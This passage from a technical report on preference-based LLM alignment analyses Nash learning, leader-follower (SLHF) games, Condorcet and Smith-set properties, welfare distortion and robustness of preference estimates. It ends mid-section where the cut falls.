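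The extra condition makes a win raise the payoff by as much as a loss of the same size lowers it. If losses counted for more than wins, the responses in a cycle would average less than the payoff for a tie, because they win some comparisons clearly and lose others clearly. A response that loses narrowly to every member of the cycle could then become the solution.

Shi and colleagues read Ψ as a description of error in a learned preference model. On this reading, a model that gets every majority right preserves the Condorcet winner even if its probabilities are badly off. Real errors vary from pair to pair, so no single function Ψ describes them, but the proofs still apply because they use only the direction of the majorities and the symmetry of the payoff. Smith consistency also requires the model's outputs for (y, y') and (y', y) to sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference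 models used in practice do not ensure this. A developer can enforce it by averaging the model's output for (y, y') with one minus its output for (y', y). A small error can still reverse a near-tie, such as a 51–49 majority.

### A Leader that loses to every alternative

SLHF has no such protection. Without penalties, its Leader picks the response with the best worst case. In voting theory this is the Simpson-Kramer rule, also called minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The cap of one half on the Leader's score never changes which response comes first. The rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Voting theorists have long known that if there is none, the rule can elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate that loses to every other by a majority.

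Four responses are enough for an example. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and each of the three beats D with probability 0.55. Shi and colleagues use preferences with this structure in their proofs but do not apply them to SLHF. The calculation for the Leader is new to this report and can be checked by hand.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | against D | Worst case |
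|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The Leader plays D, even though a majority prefers every alternative to it. The Nash policy plays A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. It ties with each of those three and beats D 55% of the time. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery, an idea that *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). The Smith set here is {A, B, C}, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem no Nash policy plays D.

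The Leader's choice is correct by its own standard, because against a rival that reads each response before answering, the Leader has a win rate of 0.45 and the Nash policy only 1/3. The Leader favours D whenever the majorities within the cycle are larger than the majorities against D, unless the Follower is heavily penalised and so cannot concentrate on the one reply that beats A. With a uniform reference, the Leader goes back to favouring A, B and C once the Follower's penalty weight τ_F exceeds about 0.14, far above the 0.001 that Pásztor and colleagues used.

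The table does not determine how bad it is to choose D, because two very different populations can produce it. In both, the annotators are divided equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with D then inserted into each ranking. In one population, 45% of each group put D first and 55% put it last, so choosing D gives most people the answer they like least. In the other, 35% of each group put D second and 65% put it third, so D is a compromise that nobody ranks first or last. Both populations have the same pairwise probabilities, so no method in this literature that works from the preference function can distinguish them.

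### Matching the spread of opinion

Staying inside the Smith set does not make a policy reflect how opinion divides. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the Nash policy always gives that response. Under a Bradley-Terry model, an alternative target is the preference-matching policy

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_y' exp(r(y')),

which would give the two responses 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues asked whether some payoff makes π* the unique Nash equilibrium strategy.

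Such payoffs exist in theory. If π_i is the target probability of response i, out of n possible responses, then the payoff π_i + π_j, minus 1 when i = j, has the target π* as a solution. But computing this payoff requires the target probabilities themselves, including a normalising sum over every possible response, and comparisons give only the ratio π_i/π_j. Shi and colleagues therefore count a payoff as learnable if it equals a constant C when the two responses are the same and f(π_i/π_j) otherwise, where f is smooth and neither f nor C depends on the target or on n. They prove that no learnable payoff works for every target.

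The argument starts from a property of unique equilibria. If a policy that uses every response is the only solution, then it must earn the same payoff against each response the opponent might give, or some nearby policy would also be a solution. So the sum over i of π_i times the payoff against j has to be equal for all j. Shifting a little probability between two responses, and requiring the equality to survive, restricts f to the form

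f(z) = a log z + b + c/z.

With this f, the payoff against response j depends on j only through the expression

−a log π_j + (C − b + c(n − 1)) π_j.

This is constant for all possible π_j only if a = 0 and C − b + c(n − 1) = 0. The second equation can hold for every n only if c = 0 and b = C. Every payoff is then the same constant, so every policy is a solution and π* is not unique. As Shi and colleagues note, the argument does not apply to a payoff that may depend on n, but nobody knows the number of possible responses to a prompt.

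The impossibility theorem covers only games without a KL penalty, and adding one can make matching possible. With the log-odds payoff, a uniform reference policy and a KL weight of τ = 1, each player's best policy under a Bradley-Terry model is proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the target. Real reference models are far from uniform, so in practice the result would be the target reweighted by π_ref. Matching is also not always desirable. It represents divided annotators fairly on a question of taste, but on a question of fact it gives the wrong answer as often as the annotators prefer it.

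### When the user chooses among several answers

A model can also serve divided users by offering several answers and letting each user pick. Cai and Zheng analyse what win rate such a model can guarantee against every rival. The model draws k responses independently from one policy, the rival gives one response, and the model wins if the user likes at least one of the k as much as the rival's.

Cai and Zheng prove that for any small ε, there is a population whose unique Nash policy guarantees a win rate of at most 1/2 + ε, however many responses k are drawn. This happens because the Nash policy can repeat the same response. When 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, it always answers A, and ten copies of A still lose to B with 49% of users. If a policy instead answers A or B with equal probability, two draws fail a user only if both miss that user's favourite, so the policy wins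 at least 87% of the time against either response.

With k answers, the best guarantee that holds for every population is k/(k + 1), or 67% for two answers and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng reach it with a game of k + 1 players, in which each player submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium all players use the same policy, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. A rival can't raise that rate by switching to another policy, so one of the other k responses wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time. No higher rate can be guaranteed in general, because if all rankings of a very large set of responses are equally common, a rival that picks at random has about a 1/(k + 1) chance of supplying the user's favourite.

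The effect of adding players depends on how the game is defined. If the payoff averages the separate win rates against each opponent, the ordinary Nash policy is still an equilibrium, so adding players changes nothing in theory.

When a policy built for k answers supplies only one, the guarantee that Cai and Zheng prove falls to 1/(k + 1), which is 10% for a policy built for nine. The gain from offering several answers also relies on users recognising the one they like best, as does the benefit of repeated sampling in SLHF. Cai and Zheng suggest that a provider could train a second model to choose on the user's behalf, but then the guarantee depends on that model choosing correctly.

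### How much average welfare comparisons can secure

Win rates count each preference equally, whether it is strong or slight. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the resulting loss in utility. In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y over y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). This is a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user, so the population can have any mixture of tastes. β sets how reliably choices follow utility. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5.

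The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case of this ratio over populations, in the limit of unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the available average utility. In their alignment setting, the method's policy and the best permitted policy must both stay within the same fixed KL distance of the reference policy.

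| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least (1 − o(1))β and at most O(β²) | At least e^(Ω(β)), or unbounded in β for some ways of sampling comparison pairs |
| Nash learning | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |
| Lower limit for any method | (1/2 + o(1))β | (1/2 + o(1))β |

The term o(1) vanishes as β grows, O(β²) means at most a constant times β², and Ω(β) means at least a constant times β. DPO shares a row with RLHF because the two are equivalent in this analysis. The lower limit applies to every method if each user supplies one comparison. If users supply more, it still applies to methods that meet a relaxed version of the rule against electing a Condorcet loser, including RLHF and Nash learning.

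The bound for Nash learning has a short proof, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out in full. Write s = 2σ(β) − 1. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (β/2)u − sv.

The left side is a user's probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second. If the first response is drawn from the Nash policy and the second from the policy with the highest average utility, the left side averaged over users is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. Therefore (β/2) times the Nash policy's average utility is at least s times the best average utility, and the distortion is at most β/(2s). This bound is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10, so the Nash policy achieves at least 92%, 39% and 20% of the best average utility, respectively.

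The same steps give a weaker result for the SLHF Leader, because its win rate can fall below one half. If its worst-case win rate is v, its average utility is at least 2s/β times the best average utility, minus 2(1 − 2v)/β. For small v, this bound may guarantee nothing.

The guarantee weakens as choices become more reliable because a user who sometimes picks the worse response reveals that the two are close in value, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only their order. Suppose β = 10 and 43% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 57% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. B then wins 50.2% of comparisons, so the Nash policy always answers B and achieves an average utility of 0.11, whereas always answering A would achieve 0.43. A population of users who are all nearly indifferent would produce the same comparison data, and for them B would be a fine choice. Many repeated comparisons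 from each user would distinguish the two populations, but preference datasets seldom contain such repeats.

Gölz and colleagues show that the Nash bound holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of sampling the pairs. RLHF lacks this robustness partly because a fitted reward depends on which responses are in the data. These results describe the worst case, though, and RLHF can do better on a given population, as it did with the five annotators above. The bound is also relative to the best policy the KL limit allows, so if the limit excludes every good response, even a policy with a distortion of 1 is poor.

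### Minorities, outsiders and mistakes

Average welfare can be high while one group gets nothing. Always giving a 60% majority its favourite answer can even produce the highest average that any single policy can achieve. Brodkey and colleagues state that the welfare guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups. For systems that know something about their users, they propose an algorithm that learns one policy that responds to group membership. It achieves the same distortion bound within every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the algorithm's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

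Both training and deployment need the group labels, so a minority that nobody listed as a group gets no guarantee of its own. The bound on a group's error shrinks only as that group supplies more comparisons, and it grows with the number of candidate responses, so the open-ended output of a language model is a much harder case than a choice among four coffees.

People who don't make the comparisons have no vote under any of these methods. Suppose users ask for gossip about a private individual and every annotator prefers the most damaging answer. That answer meets every criterion in this section because it is the Condorcet winner, the only member of the Smith set and, if only the annotators' utilities count, the policy with the highest average welfare. Cai and colleagues describe Nash alignment as non-domination in comparisons rather than maximisation of a hidden utility, but a response can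 be undominated among annotators and still harm someone they never considered.

Mistakes that annotators share carry over to the policy in the same way. The model of Gölz and colleagues allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. But if most annotators prefer a confident but wrong medical answer because they cannot tell that it is wrong, their preference counts as utility in the model, and a policy with low distortion will give the wrong answer.

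## What survives when the preference function is estimated with error

The guarantees in the previous two sections assumed exact preference probabilities. In practice, a developer fits an estimate p̂ to a finite set of comparisons and computes the equilibrium of p̂ instead. Its guarantee falls short of the exact one by at most the error in p̂, so it is useful only if that error is small on the pairs of responses that determine the game's outcome.

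### Both floors fall by the size of the error

Suppose that p̂(y ≻ y') is within η of the true p(y ≻ y') for every pair of responses. Let π̂ be the Nash policy of the estimate, again without KL penalties. Under p̂ it wins at least half the time against any rival. A win rate is an average over pairs, and averaging cannot enlarge an error, so

p(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ p̂(π̂ ≻ π') − η ≥ 1/2 − η.

The SLHF Leader picks the response ŷ with the best estimated worst case, m̂(y) = min_y' p̂(y ≻ y'). If every number in a list moves by at most η, the minimum also moves by at most η. The Leader's true floor is therefore at least m̂(ŷ) − η. (These bounds and the example below are this report's own derivations.)

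The order of moves gives no extra protection from estimation error, since the Follower and the Nash rival both respond to p̂ and neither can exploit the errors in it. A better proof can't improve the Nash bound either. If people prefer B to A 52% of the time, an error of just over 0.02 can make the estimate favor A. The Nash policy then always answers A and wins only 48% of the time against B.

If the estimated preferences are off by at most η, the Nash policy's worst-case win rate falls at most η below its optimum, because that optimum is one half whatever the preferences are. The Leader's optimum depends on the preferences, so the Leader can fall up to 2η short. This happens if the estimate overrates the chosen response by η and underrates the best one by η.

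KL penalties do not depend on preferences, so the penalised payoffs also move by at most η. The policy can change much more, because an error of η in the Leader's values V can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of up to exp(2η/τ_L). With η = 0.02, that factor is 1.5 at a penalty weight τ_L of 0.1, and e^40 at the weight of 0.001 that Pásztor and colleagues used. Two developers with nearly identical estimates could therefore get very different models with almost the same floors.

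### A small error that changes the Leader's answer

The three groups from the earlier cycle rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A developer estimates their shares as (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), but the true shares are (0.34, 0.36, 0.30). The estimated p(A ≻ B) is therefore 0.66 instead of 0.64 and the estimated p(C ≻ A) is 0.64 instead of 0.66, while p(B ≻ C) is correct at 0.70, so η = 0.02.

The worst-case win rates of A, B and C equal the three shares. The Leader therefore plays A under the estimate, although B is the right choice. The Nash policy of the estimate is (0.40, 0.28, 0.32), and its true win rates are 0.512 against A and 0.492 against each of B and C.

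| Policy computed from the estimate | Floor under the estimate | True floor | Best achievable floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLHF Leader (always A) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Nash policy (0.40, 0.28, 0.32) | 0.50 | 0.492 | 0.50 |

The Leader's answer changes, but it loses only 0.02, because an error this small can only reverse the order of responses that are nearly tied. The Nash policy loses less here because it gives A, the response that the estimate overrates, only 40% of the time. This advantage does not always hold: in the two-response case above, the Nash policy loses the full amount.

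### Why the error is rarely small on every pair

Estimating one preference probability to within 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 comparisons. Doing this for all 4,950 pairs among a hundred responses would take almost 12 million. Developers instead train a model on a few comparisons per prompt and rely on it to generalise.

How well an estimated preference function generalises varies a great deal by type of question. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a Bradley-Terry reward and a general preference model on the same data and tested both on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is known to be better. Starting from the open model Llama-3-8B, the general model picked the better response in 98.9% of ordinary chat pairs but only 65.2% of hard chat pairs. Starting from the smaller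 Gemma-2B, it got 40.5% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. The Bradley-Terry rewards did about as well on chat (65.0% and 40.8% of the hard pairs), but on reasoning the general model led by 94.8% to 87.8% with Llama. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore removed some of the error, but almost none on the hard chat pairs. If nearly everyone agrees about a pair and the estimate falls on the wrong side of one half, η is close to one half or larger, so the floor of 1/2 − η is close to zero or negative and gives no useful guarantee.

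Training makes this worse by moving the policy away from the models that generated the responses in the dataset. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the trained policy's probability for a response exceeded the starting model's by an average factor of more than e^25, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7B and 2B versions of Gemma. A developer might well train one of these models on responses from the other, but a dataset from one can contain almost nothing like the other's responses.

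### Which comparisons the data must cover

A guarantee does not need accuracy on every pair, and the theory of offline learning, in which the learner gets a fixed dataset and nothing more, identifies the pairs that matter. It first needs a measure of how far information spreads from the data to a new pair. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, use the ratio

D²(x, y, y') = sup over g, h of (g(x, y, y') − h(x, y, y'))² / E_data[(g − h)²],

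where g and h range over the preference functions that the model could represent. A value of 100 means that two candidates whose typical difference on the data is 0.01 can differ by as much as 0.1 on the new pair. A flexible model has more ways to disagree off the data, so the same dataset covers less for it.

Single-policy coverage requires this ratio to be small on average over the target policy's responses. Unilateral coverage also requires it to stay small when one response comes from the Nash policy and the other from any rival policy. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that single-policy coverage is not enough to learn an equilibrium and that unilateral coverage is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Their games have many steps, and the preference game is the one-step case. Single-policy coverage does suffice for a single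 decision-maker with a reward, a contrast that *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) also draws.

Data that cover the equilibrium pair may not be enough to identify the Nash policy. Suppose A and C each beat B 60% of the time, and the dataset contains many comparisons of A with B, C with B, A with A and C with C, but none of A with C. The Nash policy always answers A if the population prefers A to C 60% of the time, and always answers C if it prefers C to A 60% of the time. The data cover the equilibrium pair in both cases, but comparing a response with itself provides no information, and no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The safest choice is to answer A or C with equal probability, which guarantees a win rate of only 45%.

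A Bradley-Terry model would fill in the missing comparison between A and C by assumption. In that model, equal win rates over B imply equal rewards, so it would predict that A and C tie. Inferences like this are why a reward model needs fewer comparisons, but this prediction is wrong in both populations.

*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes unilateral coverage as a cross in the payoff table, centred on the equilibrium. If the Nash policy always gives the same one of 100 responses, the cross contains 99 of the 4,950 pairs, but we can't tell which 99 until we have found the equilibrium. The paper shows that the data must cover the full cross in the worst case, but that in some games they need only cover the replies that could still be best under an optimistic estimate.

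By the same reasoning, certifying a Leader's response in SLHF requires data that cover that response against every reply the Follower might make. When the Leader randomises, this requirement is stricter than in the Nash game. The Follower can choose a different reply to each response, so averaging over the Leader's responses no longer dilutes the errors.

Collecting new comparisons during training does not always solve the problem, even though annotators then judge the current policy's responses. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that a standard iterative method can need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially in 1/τ, because the reference policy almost never produces the responses that would reveal the trained policy's weakness. In the game constructed for the proof, with τ = 0.01, the duality gap can remain at a constant size with 95% probability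 even after about 900 million comparisons. The paper proposes training a separate policy to find poorly covered opponents and sampling comparisons from that policy.

### Pessimism as a game against the data

When coverage is uneven, the usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the worst value consistent with the data. Suppose response S has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with a baseline and response T has won 4 of 4. T has the higher estimated win rate, but four wins in a row would not be very surprising even if its true win rate were only 47%. The data for S make any win rate below 57% implausible, so a pessimistic method chooses S.

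*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) splits the amount by which a policy trained on an estimated reward falls short of a comparison policy into two parts: the reward error on the comparison policy's responses and the reward error on the trained policy's own responses. The case for pessimism is that it removes the second error, which optimisation amplifies.

Ye and colleagues build this into the Nash game. They fit p̂ by maximum likelihood and keep every candidate preference function whose predictions on the dataset are close to those of p̂. The policy then solves

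max_π min_π' min_P [ P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) ],

where P ranges over the candidates they kept. The adversary thus controls a rival policy and the preference function, and the data limit its choice of preference function. (The set of candidates is an ambiguity set.)

The proof has three steps. With high probability the true preference function is among the candidates, so the pessimistic score of any policy is at most its true worst case. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest pessimistic score, so it scores at least as well as the true Nash policy π*. And the score of π* can fall below its true value of one half only through errors on pairs that include one of its own responses. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the penalised payoff J therefore satisfies

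min_π' J(π̂, π') ≥ 1/2 − 4 √(2 log(|P|/δ) · C/n).

Here |P| is the number of initial candidates, which must include the true preference function, and C measures how badly the data cover π* against its worst-covered rival. If log(|P|/δ) is 50, a modest figure for a neural network, getting within 0.05 of one half takes 640,000 comparisons for each unit of C. Ye and colleagues conclude from the divergences they measured that C probably becomes extremely large for real language models. Few developers have the kind of data that the theorem shows would be enough.

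### When pessimism is unnecessary

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset without pessimism. They fit the preference function by least squares, compute the regularised Nash policy of the fit, and show that its duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithms, where n is the size of the dataset. The pessimistic bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Their result still requires unilateral coverage and a model class that contains the true preference function.

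The improvement comes from the KL penalty. Recall that a policy which is optimal for the wrong scores loses exactly τ times its KL divergence from the right policy. For policies of this exponential form, the divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference in logits, and the logits contain the scores divided by τ. If the scores are wrong by at most e, the loss is therefore at most

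τ · (1/2)(e/τ)² = e²/(2τ).

Halving the estimation error cuts the loss to a quarter. This scaling applies directly to the SLHF Leader, whose values V are wrong by at most η. In the Nash game, the opponent's policy also changes with the estimate, and Zhang and colleagues use antisymmetry to limit that change.

The quadratic bound helps only if the penalty is large compared with the error. With η = 0.02 and τ_L = 0.1, the Leader loses at most 0.002 in penalised payoff, compared with the bound of 2η = 0.04 that holds without any penalty. With τ_L = 0.001, the quadratic bound is 0.2, which is worse than 0.04.

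### SPAC: a policy against a critic

Pessimism over a set of candidates is hard to compute, because nobody knows how to construct such a set for a large neural network. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, propose a version, SPAC, that avoids the set. The Leader is the policy π. The Follower is a critic f, a reward function that tries to make the policy look bad while still explaining the human comparisons:

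max_π L(f̂, π), where f̂ minimises L(f, π) + λ E(f).

L(f, π) is the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y'), with y from the policy and y' from the reference policy. E(f) is the usual Bradley-Terry reward-fitting loss on the dataset, and the weight λ sets how heavily the critic's objective penalizes a bad fit. The critic can lower a response's reward without a large penalty where the data are thin, but not where they are plentiful. It therefore needs to underestimate the policy's reward only on average, not for every response.

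In each of T rounds, the theoretical algorithm finds the critic's best response f_t to the current policy, then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(f_t(x, y)/s), where s sets the step size, and renormalises. It returns an equal mixture of all T policies. Ji and colleagues use the substitution behind DPO to express the critic in terms of the ratio of successive policies, so the practical version trains only one network.

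The game as written is leader-follower but not zero-sum, because only the critic's objective contains λE(f). The algorithm still solves the zero-sum problem max_π min_f [L(f, π) + λE(f)], because λE(f) does not depend on the policy and omitting it does not change the policy's update.

The theorem assumes that a true reward r* generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, that the critic can represent r*, and that no candidate reward exceeds R in size. It also assumes single-policy coverage, through a coefficient 𝒞 that compares the error on the optimal policy's responses with the error on the reference policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward of the output falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

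𝒞κ √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R √(c/T),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and c is the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the initial one. The constant κ measures how little the labels reveal about large reward gaps. When one response almost always wins, its rate of winning hardly changes as the gap widens. κ is about 5 for R = 1 and 150 for R = 5.

The theorem requires many rounds and a λ that grows with √n, but in their experiments Ji and colleagues used three rounds, λ = 1 and a smoothed critic term. With T = 3, the last term of the bound is larger than R whenever c exceeds 3. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks still rose from 60.1 to 64.5, compared with 62.0 for DPO. The theorem does not explain that gain, and the benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning rather than how often people prefer the answers.

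If the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the theorem does not apply, because there is no r* against which to measure the policy's shortfall. Ji and colleagues remark that their theory extends to a true reward that the critic cannot represent, but cyclic preferences have no true reward at all. Pessimism does not help either, because every critic is a reward function. In the earlier example of five annotators, a majority prefers C to each alternative, but the fitted reward ranks A first. As n and λ grow, the critic converges to that fitted reward, and SPAC learns to answer A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

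### Errors that more data does not remove

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, calculate what a wrong functional form costs in a simpler setting. In each of T rounds the learner receives a prompt, samples a response and observes a noisy numerical reward. It fits the reward with a class of N functions, none of which is exactly right. Let ζ be the misspecification level, meaning the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the class. The learner adds ζ and an allowance for limited data to its estimate, which encourages it to try uncertain responses. Its total loss of penalised reward, compared with the optimal policy, is at most of the order of

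(1/τ) [ d log(NT/δ) + T ζ² ],

where d measures how many different responses the learner must try before it can predict the rest. Divided by T, the first term vanishes as data accumulate, and the second stays at ζ²/τ per round. For ζ = 0.02 that is 0.004 at τ = 0.1 but 0.4 at τ = 0.001, on a reward scale from 0 to 1 and up to a constant factor. Strong regularisation limits the damage from a wrong model, while at very small weights the bound is nearly empty.

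The basic algorithm requires ζ in advance, though Hong and colleagues describe how a learner could try several values. More importantly for preference training, their result covers only numerical rewards. They leave preference feedback and rewards with occasional very large errors to future work.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from comparisons when the error is in the labels instead of the model. In each of K episodes, M sources (annotators or automated judges) compare the learner's output with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source may deviate systematically from an ideal judge, as long as its deviations in preference probability add up to at most ω over all episodes. The paper gives an algorithm whose total loss, measured in win rate over the reference policy, is of the order of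 √(K/M) + ω, and proves that no algorithm can do better, up to constants and logarithms.

With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 100, the two terms are 50 and 100. Raising the number of sources to 100 reduces the first term to 10 but does not change the second. If the labels are treated as unbiased, the loss may grow to ω√K, which here is 10,000, the same as the number of episodes. The algorithm avoids this loss by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still uncertain, so that a few biased labels cannot dominate the fit.

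If every label is off by η, then ω = ηK and the unavoidable loss per episode is η, which is linear, as in the bound at the start of this section. Hong and colleagues get a squared error partly because they measure penalised reward, which changes little when the policy moves slightly away from the optimum. Even in the work on comparisons, the ideal judge's preferences are derived from a reward by a known formula. The lower bound still holds when cyclic preferences are allowed, because that class is wider, but the algorithm's guarantee does not.

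### Needing only one of two models to be right

A different approach is to correct the estimate with the raw labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often a policy π beats the reference policy that generated the dataset. One way is to plug a fitted preference model p̂ into the average, which fails if p̂ is wrong. Another is to reweight each label by w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x), where π̂_ref is a model of whatever produced the responses. This fails if π̂_ref is wrong. Their estimator starts from the first and uses the second to correct its mistakes. For each recorded pair (y₁, y₂) with label z, equal to 1 if the annotator chose y₁, it adds

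(1/2) [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · [z − p̂(y₁ ≻ y₂)]

to the plug-in value. If p̂ is right, the last bracket averages zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the error in p̂ exactly on average.

Suppose the reference policy answers A or B with equal probability, people prefer A 70% of the time, and π always answers A. The true win rate of π over the reference policy is 0.6, but a preference model that wrongly assigns the pair a 50% preference gives 0.5. With the correct weights, 2 for A and 0 for B, the correction averages 0.1 and brings the estimate back to 0.6. If the developer instead believes that the reference policy answers A 80% of the time, the weight for A is 1.25, the correction averages 0.0625, and the estimate is 0.5625. The remaining error of 0.0375 is the original error of 0.1 multiplied by the relative error in the weight, 0.375.

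This product also appears in the guarantee for training. Xu and colleagues' method, DRPO, maximises the corrected win rate minus a KL penalty. Without assuming Bradley-Terry, they bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy in the class. The bound consists of terms that vanish with more data and a smaller penalty, plus the product of the errors in the two models. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01. Under a Bradley-Terry model, their bound for two-step RLHF contains the full error in the reward, and their bound for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy. When developers generated the responses themselves, they know the reference policy exactly and can remove the product.

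A simulation with film reviews supports the claim about estimation. Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The error fell sharply as the data grew if at least one of the two was right, but hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons if both were wrong.

Double robustness does not solve the coverage problem. The theorem requires the weights to stay below a constant, but the weight for a whole response is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If π makes each of 300 tokens just 10% more likely than the reference policy does, the weight is about 3 trillion. Xu and colleagues cap large weights in practice, which keeps training stable but removes part of the correction.

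The method also protects a narrower quantity than the Nash policy's guaranteed minimum win rate, because, like IPO, it targets the win rate against one fixed opponent. Correcting the win rate against an arbitrary opponent would require weights for both responses in each pair, and the product of the two weights would usually be even more extreme. The correction treats the recorded labels as true, so it preserves any mistake that annotators share.

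## Guarantees against shifted preference data

Most of the bounds in the previous section treat the recorded comparisons as a sample, perhaps a noisy one, of the preferences the model should learn. They offer little protection if the annotators differ from the eventual users or if preferences change after the data is collected, because more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preferences. Some methods address this by training on the worst-case dataset within a chosen distance of the recorded one. Their guarantees depend on which parts of the data can change and by how much.

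### Training on the worst nearby dataset

The general technique is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Let P̂ be the distribution of the recorded data, D a measure of distance between distributions, and ℓ(π) the loss of policy π on one comparison. DRO solves

min_π max_{P : D(P, P̂) ≤ ρ} E_P[ℓ(π)].

The ambiguity set is the ball of distributions within radius ρ of the data. In the methods below, ℓ is usually the DPO loss −log σ(g), where the reward gap g is positive when the policy agrees with the label.

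If the deployment distribution lies in the ball, the model's average loss on it is by definition no greater than the maximum loss over the ball, which training minimised. The difficult questions are whether the ball contains the deployment distribution, whether training can solve the minimax problem, and what a low loss implies about the model.

A low loss can still allow many wrong rankings. Each comparison that the policy ranks wrongly has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.693, so a worst-case average loss of L means that at most a fraction L/0.693 of comparisons are ranked wrongly. If L is 0.5, that limit is 72%. The reference policy has a gap of zero on every comparison, so its loss is 0.693 under every distribution. Robust training can therefore always achieve a worst-case loss of 0.693 by leaving the model unchanged.

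The loss is also computed on the responses in the dataset, while users see new ones. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exogenous shifts, such as a change in users' preferences, from endogenous ones, in which the trained policy drifts away from the one that generated the data. Reweighting the old comparisons does not show how people would judge the new responses.

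### Three ways to measure distance

Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.2 on 900 comparisons and 1.5 on another 100, for an average of 0.33. Three common distances allow an adversary to raise that average in different ways.

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability from the easy comparisons to the hard ones, which raises the average loss to 0.46. With a radius of 1, it can choose any distribution.

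A Kullback-Leibler ball contains every distribution P whose divergence KL(P ‖ P̂) from the training distribution P̂ is at most a chosen radius. A radius of 0.044 lets the adversary double the share of hard comparisons from 10% to 20%. The adversary can only reweight comparisons that have positive probability under P̂, because the divergence is infinite if P gives probability to any others.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Computing it requires a measure of how far apart two comparisons are. Under a limit on this distance, the adversary can create comparisons that nobody recorded. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1 and nothing else may change, the adversary can flip up to 5% of the labels within a radius of 0.05.

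These differences matter because almost no comparison in a language dataset recurs. A KL ball centred on the finite dataset, whatever its radius, excludes any deployment distribution that includes new prompts. If none of the recorded comparisons recurs in deployment, the total-variation distance between the dataset and the deployment distribution is 1, so only a total-variation ball of the maximum radius contains the deployment distribution. A useful guarantee must therefore centre the ball on the distribution that generated the data, and a separate theorem must show that training on a finite sample approximately solves the problem defined by that ball.

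### SGPO and its regret bound

Chu and colleagues call their game over reward gaps Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO). The policy is the Leader and the distribution of gaps is the Follower. If P̂_π is the distribution that π implies on the data, the problem is

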